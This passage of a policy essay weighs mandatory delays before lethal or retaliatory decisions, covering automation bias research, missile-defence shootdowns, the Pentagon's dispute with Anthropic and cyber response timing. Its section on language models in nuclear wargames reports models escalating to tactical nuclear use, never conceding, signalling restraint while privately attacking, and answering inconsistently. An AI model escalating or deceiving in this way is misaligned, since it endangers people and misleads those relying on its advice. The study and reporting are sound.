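A few seconds can make a real difference to someone who has not been paying attention. This supports warning the officer who supervises an automatic weapon before they have to decide. It also suggests that five seconds is rather short for understanding an unfamiliar scene, since people's maps of the traffic were still improving at that point.

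A driver can see a lorry through the windscreen, but an officer on a warship usually sees symbols on a screen, after software has already decided what each one represents. Another five seconds will not reveal that a "missile" is an airliner unless the screen also shows a clue, such as a slow climb or a civilian radio signal. An officer who has watched the screen for an hour may also need much less time than a driver who has just looked up from a book.

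### Checking a machine's recommendation

People often fail to use contradictory evidence they have. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. All the students could read gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded to the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of students followed the aid.

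Time pressure increases this reliance. Rice and colleagues, in *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains under Time Pressure* (2008), found that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time, and that this could improve their performance. A good aid may be better than a hurried person. The danger comes in the rare cases where the aid is wrong, such as a mistaken warning of attack.

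More time seems to help people resist bad advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues varied how long people had to make decisions with the help of an AI model. People given more time were less influenced by the model's answer. The researchers then gave people more time when the model was less confident. Combined with an explanation of the model's answer, this improved decisions when the model was unsure and wrong. This is probably the most direct support for a delay rule in the research on human decisions, though the tasks were harmless and the participants were not soldiers.

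How people use the time also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI model's advice. One made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and another made them decide before seeing it. Taken together, the three methods led people to accept wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. People still accepted some wrong advice, and they liked the most effective methods least.

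In both designs, people could form their own view before they saw the machine's output. Under a delay rule, the hold normally begins after an AI system has recommended a strike, so reviewers start from the recommendation and look for reasons to reject it. A drafter could instead require at least one reviewer to examine the sensor data and write down a judgment before learning what the system recommended. This would take a few minutes, so it suits decisions about cyber retaliation better than decisions about an incoming missile.

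### AI models as leaders in a crisis

If an AI system helps to decide whether to escalate, its behaviour under time pressure also matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, against each other and against copies of themselves.

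On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time as each other. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could announce restraint and then attack. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

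The models often used nuclear weapons. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) highlights the higher figure of 95%, which counts threats and displays of nuclear force rather than nuclear use.

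Twelve of the games had a deadline, and nine were open-ended. Payne scored each action on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game, while Claude escalated to about the same level in both.

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
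| GPT-5.2: games with tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2: median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| Claude: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude: median peak escalation | About 850 | About 850 |

GPT-5.2 made more dangerous decisions under a deadline, but the experiment did not test whether less thinking time was the cause. A model went through the same three steps on every turn, with or without a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which the conflict would end, so a model that was behind had little time left to avoid permanent defeat. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, and two ended on the final turn with a nuclear strike. A losing side with one turn left has a reason to gamble, however long it thinks about that turn.

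The comparison also uses few games. The 17% in the table is one game in six. Payne points out that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so we cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. A scenario about the survival of a regime might lead to more violence than one about an alliance, even if neither had a deadline.

The result is still relevant to how a delay should end. A government that believes it will permanently lose the option to strike when the hold expires may face the same choice as GPT-5.2 did on its last turn. A rule could avoid this by letting the government resubmit the request after it lapses.

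### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether added sentences raised the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the possible answers in random order.

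In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

This result seems to contradict Payne's partly because the two studies count different things. Payne counted a game if a model used a nuclear weapon on any turn, and an average game lasted about 16 turns. Even a 2% chance per turn would produce nuclear use in about 28% of games if the turns were independent. That is still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. The remaining difference may arise because models in Payne's games played leaders who wanted to win, against an opponent who was also escalating.

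In the benchmark, all five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding pressure, with sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased the share of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The country being advised made a bigger difference. Averaged across models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

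Given this instability, a hold could be used to ask an AI system the same question five times, which would take only seconds or minutes. If the answers disagree, the officials reviewing them know not to rely on any single one. Officials could conclude much less from agreement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

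Neither study shows whether models decide better with more time. For a language model, time to think mostly means the amount of text it can write before it answers, and Jensen and colleagues gave every model the same limit. They also left requests for more information out of the answer options, so a model could not recommend waiting for the radar. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses, but most of the alternatives the models proposed across all topics resembled an option already listed. A fairly inexpensive follow-up could vary the amount of reasoning and add a "wait and verify" option.

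Simulations like these can expose weaknesses that a military should check for before it uses a model, such as a tendency to escalate as a deadline approaches or to give randomly varying answers. They cannot show how often a deployed system would recommend a nuclear strike, because that system would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that each configuration needs its own evaluation. Officers and officials would also decide whether to act on the system's recommendation. The results apply only to the model versions tested, which developers replace within months.

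There is also little human data to compare the models with. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios. Payne cites a wargame about a US-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but that game did not test whether more time would have improved either group's decisions.

### When the wait lasts for days

A wait of days gives anger and fear time to fade. The best-measured mandatory delay on violence is the handgun waiting period, which some US states require between purchase and delivery. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses changes in state laws since 1970 to estimate that these delays reduce gun homicides by about 17%, and finds a smaller reduction in gun suicides. This is good evidence that a delay can prevent violence even if nobody has to deliberate. The analogy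 with war is limited, though. A waiting period keeps a weapon away from a person acting on impulse, while a head of government already has weapons and usually has advisers and a plan. The law's benefit is also an average across a very large number of purchases, and someone who wants a gun for self-defence is at risk during the wait, much as a state under attack would be.

More time can also harden positions. *The Group Polarization Phenomenon* (Myers and Lamm, 1976) reviewed experiments in which people discussed a question with others who leaned the same way. The groups tended to end up with a more extreme view than their members had held at the start. If the members of a war cabinet already favour a strike, discussing it during a six-hour hold might therefore lead them to favour a larger one.

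During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, discussion led President John F. Kennedy away from an air strike. On 16 October, he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he and most of his advisers at first leaned toward a strike. They met in secret for most of a week, and on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. Payne puts the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's committee over the whole crisis at 43 hours.

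Besides having more time, the president and his advisers heard several arguments against an air strike that week. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile. Some advisers objected that a surprise attack on a small country would resemble Pearl Harbor. Others observed that they could still order an air strike after a blockade but could not undo a strike. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote in the memoir *Thirteen Days* that a decision within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier. He had opposed an early strike and was not a neutral witness, but the White House recordings also show opinion moving away from an immediate attack.

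The week of discussion did not correct every mistake. The advisers never learned that Soviet troops in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. The military chiefs recommended air strikes throughout. Waiting was relatively safe because the Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, and work on the sites was unfinished. If the missiles had been ready to fire and Moscow had known they had been found, Kennedy might not have felt able to spend six days talking.

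In July 1914, European governments had more time than Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis and still went to war. A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June. Austria-Hungary did not send its ultimatum to Serbia until 23 July, and declared war on 28 July. By 4 August, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also at war.

Austria-Hungary used the weeks before the ultimatum mostly to prepare. It secured a promise of German support in early July, and its leaders then spent much of the time wording demands they expected Serbia to reject. They also delayed the ultimatum until the French president had left a meeting with the Russian government, to make it harder for France and Russia to coordinate a response. Other governments did not know what was coming and could do little with the time. Once the ultimatum was public, the deadlines were very short. Serbia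 had 48 hours to answer, and on 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising its army.

Two cases are too few to establish whether longer deliberation prevents wars, and historians still argue about the causes of both outcomes. But the cases do show what to look for in a proposed delay. Kennedy's advisers disagreed, received new information and had an alternative they could try before attacking. The leaders in Vienna had largely settled on war and used the time to arrange it.

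Austria-Hungary had something like a consent rule. Its government needed the agreement of the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, who opposed an immediate attack on Serbia because it might bring Russia into the war. He held out for about a week while colleagues argued that Germany expected action, then agreed to the ultimatum on 14 July.

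## Missile and drone defence

Missile and drone defence is the strongest case against a delay rule. When a weapon is incoming, a delay meant to protect lives can lead to deaths, while shooting usually destroys only an uncrewed object. Kennedy's advisers could deliberate for days during the Cuban missile crisis because no weapon was on its way. The main complication is that crews sometimes misidentify an aircraft with people aboard and shoot at it.

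### How an engagement runs

A radar or infrared sensor first detects an object, and software joins successive detections into a track, which gives the object's position, speed and heading. The next step is to classify the track as a missile, a drone, an aircraft or something harmless. Speed and altitude help, as does an aircraft's transponder, which answers a radio query with a code identifying the aircraft as friendly or civilian. The software then ranks the threats, assigns a weapon to each one and works out when to fire. After the shot, the sensors check whether the target is still there.

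People make many of the important choices before an attack begins. They set the criteria for calling a track hostile, mark corridors for friendly aircraft and decide how much the system may do by itself. During the attack, depending on the system, an operator may be able to correct a classification, approve or block a shot, or destroy an interceptor in flight.

Trophy and Iron Fist are Israeli systems that protect armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming grenades and anti-tank missiles. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the systems' response time in milliseconds. A grenade travelling at 300 metres per second from 100 metres away arrives in a third of a second, about as long as a person needs to press a button after seeing a light. The crew's only real decision is whether to switch the system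 on, which matters when soldiers are walking beside the vehicle because the system's blast can injure them.

Counter-rocket, artillery and mortar (C-RAM) guns protect bases and fire within seconds of radar detection. Crews can set sectors where the guns may not fire, and an operator may have a moment to confirm that a track is not a friendly aircraft.

Patriot, a truck-mounted system, and Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, reach much farther. Patriot operators can approve each shot or let the system fire automatically unless they stop it. The automatic mode is intended mainly for ballistic missiles. Aegis officers write rules in advance about which tracked objects to engage, then either give final approval themselves or let the system fire unless they veto it.

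| System | Usual targets | Time to act | What a person can do during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy, Iron Fist | Grenades and missiles fired at a vehicle | Milliseconds | Nothing |
| C-RAM | Shells and rockets | Seconds | Sometimes confirm or block the shot |
| Aegis, Patriot | Missiles and aircraft | Seconds to minutes | Approve each shot, or watch and veto |

Drones are often much slower than missiles. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 km, and travels only 250 metres during a five-second hold. A large raid can remove this advantage. If 40 such drones arrive together and one operator holds each shot for five seconds, one after another, the holds take up all 200 seconds. The operator could approve fire against the whole group at once, but would then not assess each object separately.

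### What Directive 3000.09 says about defensive weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts from senior review operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers weapons defending bases, ships, vehicles and aircraft with people in them. The weapon can be some distance from what it defends if a network connects the two.

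These systems are exempt only from the review by senior officials. They must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", pass realistic tests, and give operators a clear display and a clear way to switch functions off. Officials must document that a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before formal development and again before fielding.

A separate clause exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. An uncrewed boat therefore gets a wider exemption than a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard. This is hard to justify, since a delay puts fewer lives at risk when the boat is empty. The restriction to "materiel" targets is also a limited safeguard, because it rules out weapons that target people directly but still allows attacks on aircraft with people inside.

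The directive sets no minimum time for human judgment. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. In August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. That is the latest version whose status is clear, and a drafter would need to check whether it has been replaced before relying on it.

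Congress may put much of the directive into law. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require ways for operators to intervene or end an engagement, manual control if the system fails, and records of how it selected targets. Liang also describes a proposed repository of failures and near misses. For missile defence, these records could show how often a few more seconds would expose a false track, a figure nobody seems to have.

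### A five-second floor

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting engagement. Its essay, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, describes an intelligence officer on a destroyer. Software identifies, with 94% confidence, a fast attack boat closing on an aircraft carrier. The officer has time to read the score but not to consider why it might be wrong, for example because the radio signal matched to the boat came from somewhere else. She approves the strike, and the system records that a human made the decision.

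ARI argues that an officer must perceive what is there, then understand it, then predict what will happen next, and that each step takes time. The lower limit, about three seconds, comes from the studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. Five seconds lies between that and the upper limit, for which ARI cites combat research in which identification got significantly worse when position updates arrived about ten seconds late.

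The upper limit is the weaker part of this argument. Those combat studies measured the effect of old data, but an officer who waits ten seconds at a screen that keeps updating still has current data. ARI also observes that US systems already tolerate communication delays, but those delays make the data officers see older without giving anyone more time to think.

The minimum delay would not apply to systems that engage inbound munitions, such as Trophy and C-RAM, because they must fire before the munition hits. Operational commanders could waive the delay in other cases, or lengthen it where many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous. It would still apply to decisions to use lethal force against people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when those decisions are not time-critical.

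ARI concedes that a five-second minimum delay will put US forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed. How much this matters depends on the engagement. If two ships are in range of each other, the one that fires five seconds earlier may win. A commander would probably waive the delay in that situation, but if every fast opponent justified a waiver, the delay would apply mostly to slower opponents.

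Against slow opponents, a five-second delay may be too short. The officer can think of the right question in that time, but she probably can't get an answer. A boat moving at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds and 1.2 km in a minute. If it is still 15 km away, the destroyer has time for a one-minute delay, which is long enough to radio another ship or point a camera at the boat.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

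ARI uses a shootdown from the Iraq war to show how little time operators can have. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed it was heading for them. The Tornado's transponder did not respond, probably because it had failed.

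ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Five extra seconds would have been a much bigger change on the first account than on the second.

The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the board did not say how long this would have taken, and a five-second hold would have saved the aircraft only if the system had reclassified it within that time. ARI acknowledges that the case does not prove its floor would have prevented the shootdown.

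The floor might not have applied, because ARI excludes inbound projectiles and the system had classified the Tornado as one. Any exemption that relies on the system's own classification will fail when that classification is wrong. An exemption should therefore depend on something the crew can check separately, such as a speed that no aircraft can reach.

Preparation before the battle would have been a more reliable remedy. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not see the wider airspace. Its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, although the only relevant enemy was Iraq. The sky was full of coalition aircraft and the Iraqi air force was not flying, so such a missile was unlikely from the start. Narrower criteria would have reflected that without slowing the crew down.

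### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Several of them believed it was descending toward the ship, but the Aegis system's recordings showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

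The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had first planned to shoot when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about ten nautical miles away while his crew sent radio warnings that went unanswered. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read their data.

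Another five seconds would have lengthened the decision by about 2%, and in that time someone could have read the altitude aloud twice and noticed that it was rising. The crew already had the information they needed, but no rule required them to check it. Such a rule could have barred anyone from firing at a possible aircraft until a second person had read its altitude and transponder code from the screen.

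The crew had reason to be afraid, because fourteen months earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The two death tolls can be used to estimate roughly how sure Rogers needed to be that he was under attack. If holding fire against a real attacker would lead to 37 deaths and firing at an airliner would kill 290 people, firing saves lives on average only when the chance of a real attack is above 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89%. A captain may reasonably give more weight to his own crew, and a fighter might have done more damage than the missiles that hit the Stark. Both considerations lower the threshold, but it would still be about 74% if the expected loss were 100 sailors.

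Operators in Kuwait trusted incorrect output from their system, and the crew of the Vincennes misread Aegis's correct measurements of the airliner's movement. Full automation might still not have saved the airliner, because people had set the rules and labelled the aircraft an F-14.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a hypothetical missile attack became part of a public dispute about who may restrict a military AI system. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had supplied the Pentagon under terms that barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thought the terms were too restrictive and tested them with scenarios.

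*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates one such exchange to early December 2025. Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Claude could help stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse because of its restriction on autonomous weapons. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

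A Washington Post story, which The Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, dates the conversation to January 2026 and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. In it, a defence official summarised Amodei's reply as an offer to take a call and work something out. The story treats this as the meeting Albergotti had already described, so at least one account probably has the date wrong.

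Anthropic called the claim about Amodei's reply "patently false". A spokesman said that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would allow missile defence. People familiar with the company's view told Albergotti that it had offered to exempt missile defence from its ban on autonomous weapons.

Michael's own account supports part of this. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that in a March podcast interview he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He argued that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space against an incoming weapon. He recalled that Anthropic offered an exception for this case and another for a drone swarm. Both sides therefore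 agree that the company was willing to permit missile defence, but they disagree about whether Amodei also suggested a phone call.

If he did, it was a bad answer to that scenario. A rule that requires a call to a supplier is a consent rule, and a company executive might not pick up within 90 seconds, let alone understand the situation. An exception already in the contract takes no time during an attack.

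Michael objected to exceptions because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. This is a fair criticism of a list that grows one scenario at a time, but it is less persuasive against an exception for a whole class of targets. Permission to intercept any uncrewed weapon in flight toward people would cover hypersonic missiles, drone swarms and Michael's other example, a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones. It would also cover weapons that nobody has built yet. It would not cover everything the Pentagon wanted, which included autonomy for its own armed drones and underwater vehicles. Anthropic held that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

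The Pentagon also feared a sudden refusal. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the forces had used it. Anthropic described the question as routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's alarm that troops could be in danger in a future operation if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". An unexpected hold in the middle of a battle would be dangerous for the same reason, but commanders can plan around a delay rule they know about and have trained with.

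Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion that gives these dates.

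Courts have since reached opposite results on two parallel designations. In August, a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other, which rests on a 2018 procurement law, by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude.

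On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Trump's June memorandum addresses the same fear for all suppliers. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier would therefore find it hard to impose a delay on its own. Under the memorandum, the government could still adopt a delay itself and tell suppliers to build it in.

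### Where interception stops being defensive

Michael's claim that a shot in space carries little risk is most plausible for a warhead already falling toward an American city. Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence programme, would also put interceptors in orbit. They are attractive because they could hit a missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when its engine is burning brightly and it has not yet released warheads or decoys.

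At that stage, the missile is still over or near the country that launched it, and its destination may be unclear. The launch could be a test, an attack on a third country or an attempt to put a satellite into orbit. China sends dozens of rockets into orbit each year, so in peacetime a rocket rising from its territory is almost certainly harmless. Shooting one down by mistake would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. A rival might also fear that the United States could use the same interceptors to destroy its satellites, or to block its retaliation after a US first strike.

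The boost phase leaves little time for a mandatory delay before each shot. Leaders could instead deliberate about when to arm the interceptors, and keep them unarmed until there is strong evidence of an attack. But a surprise attack might then get past the interceptors in its first minutes, leaving ground- and sea-based defences to deal with the warheads later.

At lower altitudes, the main danger is mistaking an aircraft for a missile. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, a speed similar to that of many cruise missiles. A ballistic missile usually arrives far faster than any aircraft, so speed distinguishes the two quite well if the radar track is real, but some tracks are false. On 2 April 2003, ten days after the Tornado shootdown, another Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot after its system wrongly indicated a ballistic missile.

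In January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. Iran had just fired missiles at US forces in Iraq and expected retaliation. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to Iran's official investigation, the operator could not reach his command centre and fired anyway, although procedure required him to hold fire unless he received an order. Nothing in the equipment enforced that rule.

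Destroying a launcher before it fires differs from interception, even if the same radar finds the target. A C-RAM radar can calculate where a mortar shell came from, and a battery can fire back at that spot. The shell is uncrewed and already in flight, but the mortar has people around it and may be in a residential street. Directive 3000.09 exempts local defence that intercepts attacks, so applying the exemption to return fire would be a stretch.

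Strikes on missile launchers in another country carry an even greater risk of escalation, and attackers often misidentify their targets. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's later survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. A strike may be urgent, because a launcher's crew can fire and drive away within minutes. But the only harm from waiting is the damage done by missiles that the defences fail to stop, so good interceptors make it easier to delay a strike on the launcher.

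### Which engagements could bear a delay

A mandatory delay makes sense only when the target might not be a missile or drone, or when the shot would hit people or territory rather than a weapon in flight.

| Engagement | Main cost of waiting | Delay it could bear |
|---|---|---|
| Grenade or missile fired at a vehicle | The vehicle and its crew | None |
| Shells and rockets fired at a base | Lives on the base | None |
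| Clearly identified missile | The chance of a second shot, then the target | None |
| Single slow drone | 250 metres of its approach for every five seconds | A few seconds, if other aircraft are near |
| Drone swarm | Drones that get through | One brief decision for the whole group |
| Track that could be a crewed aircraft | Depends on its distance and speed | Until a check is complete or the last useful shot |
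| Armed boat still far away | 100 metres of its approach for every five seconds | A minute or more |
| Rocket rising over another country | The chance to hit it during boost | Deliberation before arming the interceptors |
| Launcher on another country's territory | Missiles that the defences miss | Minutes to hours, with a second person's consent |

A fixed delay is a poor rule when a track might be an aircraft, because five seconds is too long if the track is already close and needlessly short if it is 80 km away. The system could instead display the time left until the last useful shot, and withhold fire until someone has checked the track's altitude, speed and transponder code against its classification. A ship facing a supersonic sea-skimming missile may have about 15 seconds in total, so the check has to be automatic or the crew has to skip it.

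The rule also needs a default for when the last chance to intercept comes before the check is complete. Near a busy air route in peacetime, the default should be to hold fire, since the evidence would have to be very strong to justify the risk of killing hundreds of passengers. Over a battlefield closed to civilian traffic, where friendly aircraft keep to known corridors and the enemy is firing cruise missiles, the default can be to shoot.

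## Cyber defence and cyber retaliation

A defender whose network is under attack may have only seconds to act, like a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. But the defender has a wider range of responses, from disconnecting a single machine, which people outside the organisation may not notice, to attacking the power grid of the state that seems responsible. A mandatory delay of an hour would often be too long for disconnecting the machine and too short for deciding whether to attack the grid.

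### How far each response reaches

Isolating a machine means disconnecting it from the network so that an intruder who controls it cannot use it to reach other machines. Software can do this in less than a second. If the alarm is false, the disconnection mainly harms the organisation's own staff and customers, though the harm can be serious. In May 2021, criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and many petrol stations ran out of fuel before the pipeline restarted five days later.

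Blocking traffic means refusing data from particular addresses or of a particular type. A defender can start and stop a block almost instantly, but the block also shuts out harmless users who share an address with the attacker or send the same type of data. Isolation and blocking are both forms of containment, meaning cyber defence confined to the defender's own systems.

To disable the servers used in an attack, the defender has to enter someone else's network. Attackers usually send their commands through rented or hijacked machines, often in a country uninvolved in the dispute. The owner of a hijacked server may be a small business that knows nothing about the attack, and one machine can host hundreds of unrelated websites. When the US military took down an extremist web forum in 2008, it reportedly disrupted more than 300 other servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

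A cyberattack on another state could damage its power grid, military networks or government records. The effects can spread to people the attacker never meant to hit. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. The attack also cut the remote connection to thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

| Response | Time available | Can the defender undo it? | Who may be hit by mistake |
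|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one's own machines | Seconds to minutes | Usually, within minutes | The defender's staff and customers |
| Blocking traffic | Seconds to minutes | Yes, almost at once | Harmless users of the same address or service |
| Disabling servers in a third country | Minutes if they are directing an attack, otherwise days | Sometimes, but deleted data may be lost | The servers' owners, their other customers and the host country |
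| Striking another state's systems | Days or longer | Often not | An innocent state, or civilians anywhere the damage spreads |

### How fast attacks spread

The best-known case for automatic defence is the Slammer worm of January 2003, a program that copied itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. It infected at least 75,000 machines, put cash machines out of action and led airlines to cancel flights. Slammer contained no destructive code and caused this disruption only by flooding networks with copies of itself.

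At that early rate, the number of infected machines grows by half during a five-second hold and about 130-fold during a one-minute hold. The Code Red worm of 2001 doubled only every 37 minutes, so a one-minute hold would have added about 2%.

Within an hour of Slammer's release, people had blocked the type of traffic it used on many networks, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. They also pointed out that this block did little harm because few important services used the same type of traffic. If Slammer had travelled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more damage than the worm. Automatic blocking therefore needs a limit on how much legitimate traffic it may cut off without a person's approval.

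Unlike the Slammer worm, most intruders today break into one machine, look for passwords and use them to enter others. Security companies call the time between entering the first machine and the second the "breakout time". CrowdStrike, a large US security company, put the average for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest in 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions and counts only those it sees, but no government appears to publish comparable figures.

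AI can now do much of an intruder's work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several per second. The request rate measures activity, not breakout time, since many requests may have achieved nothing. Models have improved a lot since then, so defenders should probably plan for intrusions nearer the fast end of CrowdStrike's range.

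If an analyst takes 15 minutes to notice an alert and ten more to check it, they have four minutes left to act before an intruder of average speed in 2025 reaches a second machine. The fastest intruder would have reached one before the analyst noticed the alert.

For most office computers, it is better to isolate the machine immediately and have an analyst deliberate afterwards about whether to reconnect it. If no analyst responds, a laptop can stay disconnected overnight without much harm. A server that a hospital ward depends on may need a different default, such as reconnecting only to the systems the ward cannot do without. Operators can choose these defaults before any attack.

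### Updates that break the systems they protect

Haste can also cause damage when nobody is attacking. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file meant to help its security software recognise a new attack technique. The company's automatic checks missed the fault. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

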